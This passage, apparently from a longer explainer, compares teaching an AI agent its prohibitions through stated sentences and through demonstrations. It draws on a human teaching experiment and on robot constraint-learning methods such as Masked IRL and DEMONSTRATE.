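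The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why. Some teachers could see which objects were good or bad, but not their colour, form or filling. Written messages became much less useful because these teachers had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". Demonstrations worked about as well as before. Even for the simplest rules, pairs whose teachers wrote messages without seeing these features scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations.

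An owner who knows which files matter to her, but not what they have in common, is in the same position as those teachers. She can point to each file but can't state a rule. The experiment also supports the inference methods' assumption that demonstrators play well. Most teachers did so and left the learner to work out the rule, and 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round.

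These results are only indirect evidence about prohibitions for artificial agents. The learners were people, and a bad shape lost them one point, so collecting it could still be worthwhile on the way to several good ones. No published experiment seems to have given trained agents the same prohibition both as a sentence and as demonstrations, then counted true violations. The two lines of research also use different tests, so HazardWorld scores can't be compared with results from the ant maze.

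### What each conveys well

In the absence of such a test, the mechanisms give some idea of what to expect:

| What the agent has to learn | From a sentence | From demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| A rare hazard | One mention is enough | Nothing, unless the hazard lies on a route the expert would otherwise take |
| An exact limit | "No closer than 30 centimetres" | A range, which narrows as the expert works closer to the limit |
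| Scope | Often left to context | Only the cases in the recordings |
| An exception | Easy to state if the speaker thinks of it | Visible only if the exceptional case occurs |
| Know-how that is hard to put into words | Poorly | Well |
| Effort | Little for the speaker | Little per run for the expert, but many runs |

The strongest argument for telling an agent what it must not do, instead of showing it, is that demonstrations can miss rare hazards. A careful owner may tidy her computer for years without having a reason to delete the tax records. No recording of her work would then show that they are off limits, but she can tell the agent so in five words.

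The scope of a prohibition and its exceptions are hard to convey through either sentences or demonstrations. People leave them out of sentences, and a recording may be misleading about them. If the expert crosses the lava once to escape a fire, Scobee and Sastry's program removes "no lava" from its candidates, although the rule still holds when there is no fire. With a sentence, the owner can at least add "unless the maze is on fire" afterwards.

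Demonstrations are better than language for teaching skills such as carrying a full cup past someone's face. Sumers and colleagues note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and medical procedures rely heavily on showing, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies. In their own experiment, showing was easy for the teacher and hard for the learner. An agent's designer may be happy to leave the harder part to the agent, but the agent then needs more data.

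### A sentence for the feature, runs for the boundary

The sentence "not too close to the TV" names the relevant feature but gives no distance. Demonstrations show distances but don't name the relevant feature. On a 13 by 13 grid, each of the 169 tiles may be forbidden or not, which makes $2^{169}$ possible prohibitions. Once the sentence has reduced these to a single unknown distance, a few demonstrations can narrow it down. If the owner passes the TV at 1.1 metres, the limit can't be greater than that, and if she forgoes a shortcut at 0.8 metres, it is probably more than 0.8.

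Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a learner needs demonstrations of fewer tasks when it knows which feature a prohibition concerns. They gave a simulated robot a speed limit of 0.75 and let the learner consider only limits on speed. It recovered the correct value from demonstrations of a single task, but it needed demonstrations of ten tasks for the maze, where the forbidden places could be anywhere. However, a programmer had chosen speed as the feature. When the experts' actions were noisy, the learner no longer found the exact limit, though its robot was as safe as the experts and earned more reward.

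Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, let a sentence choose the feature. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug across a scene with a table, a laptop and a person, which it represents with 19 numbers. The user demonstrates a route and says something like "Stay away", without saying from what. Training then goes through these steps:

1. A language model receives the sentence, the demonstrated route and the shortest route between the same two points. It rewrites the sentence so that it explains the difference between the routes, for example as "Stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, it returns them all.
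2. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter for the clarified sentence. Here these are the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand.
3. A reward function learns from the demonstrations. During training, the program adds random noise to the numbers that don't matter and penalises the function if its output changes.

The first step uses the same reasoning as the inference from a detour, but a language model replaces the probability calculation. The third step makes the function less likely to learn accidental patterns, such as a preference for curved routes. It keeps the unmarked numbers because deleting them would let a single mistake in the second step hide something important from the robot.

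Hwang and colleagues report that their system performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. However, it learns a preference rather than a prohibition. In the simulated tests, staying away from the laptop was one of five equally weighted features, so other wishes could outweigh it, just as they could outweigh a fixed penalty.

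A system can also use a sentence to retrieve constraints it learned from earlier demonstrations. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) infers objectives and constraints from demonstrations of small robot tasks, then learns to predict them from the embeddings of written task descriptions. When a user describes a new task, the system can predict its constraints without a new demonstration. Any weakness in the embeddings, such as failing to distinguish "on" from "off", would presumably carry over to the constraints.

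*Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) instead turns behaviour into words. A language model reads the history of a robot's interactions with its user and writes the constraint as a sentence, which the system later gives to a language model to check proposed actions. An owner could read this sentence before the agent acts on it and correct it, for example from "don't delete spreadsheets" to "don't delete files outside this folder". She could not have made that correction with only the recording of her five deletions.
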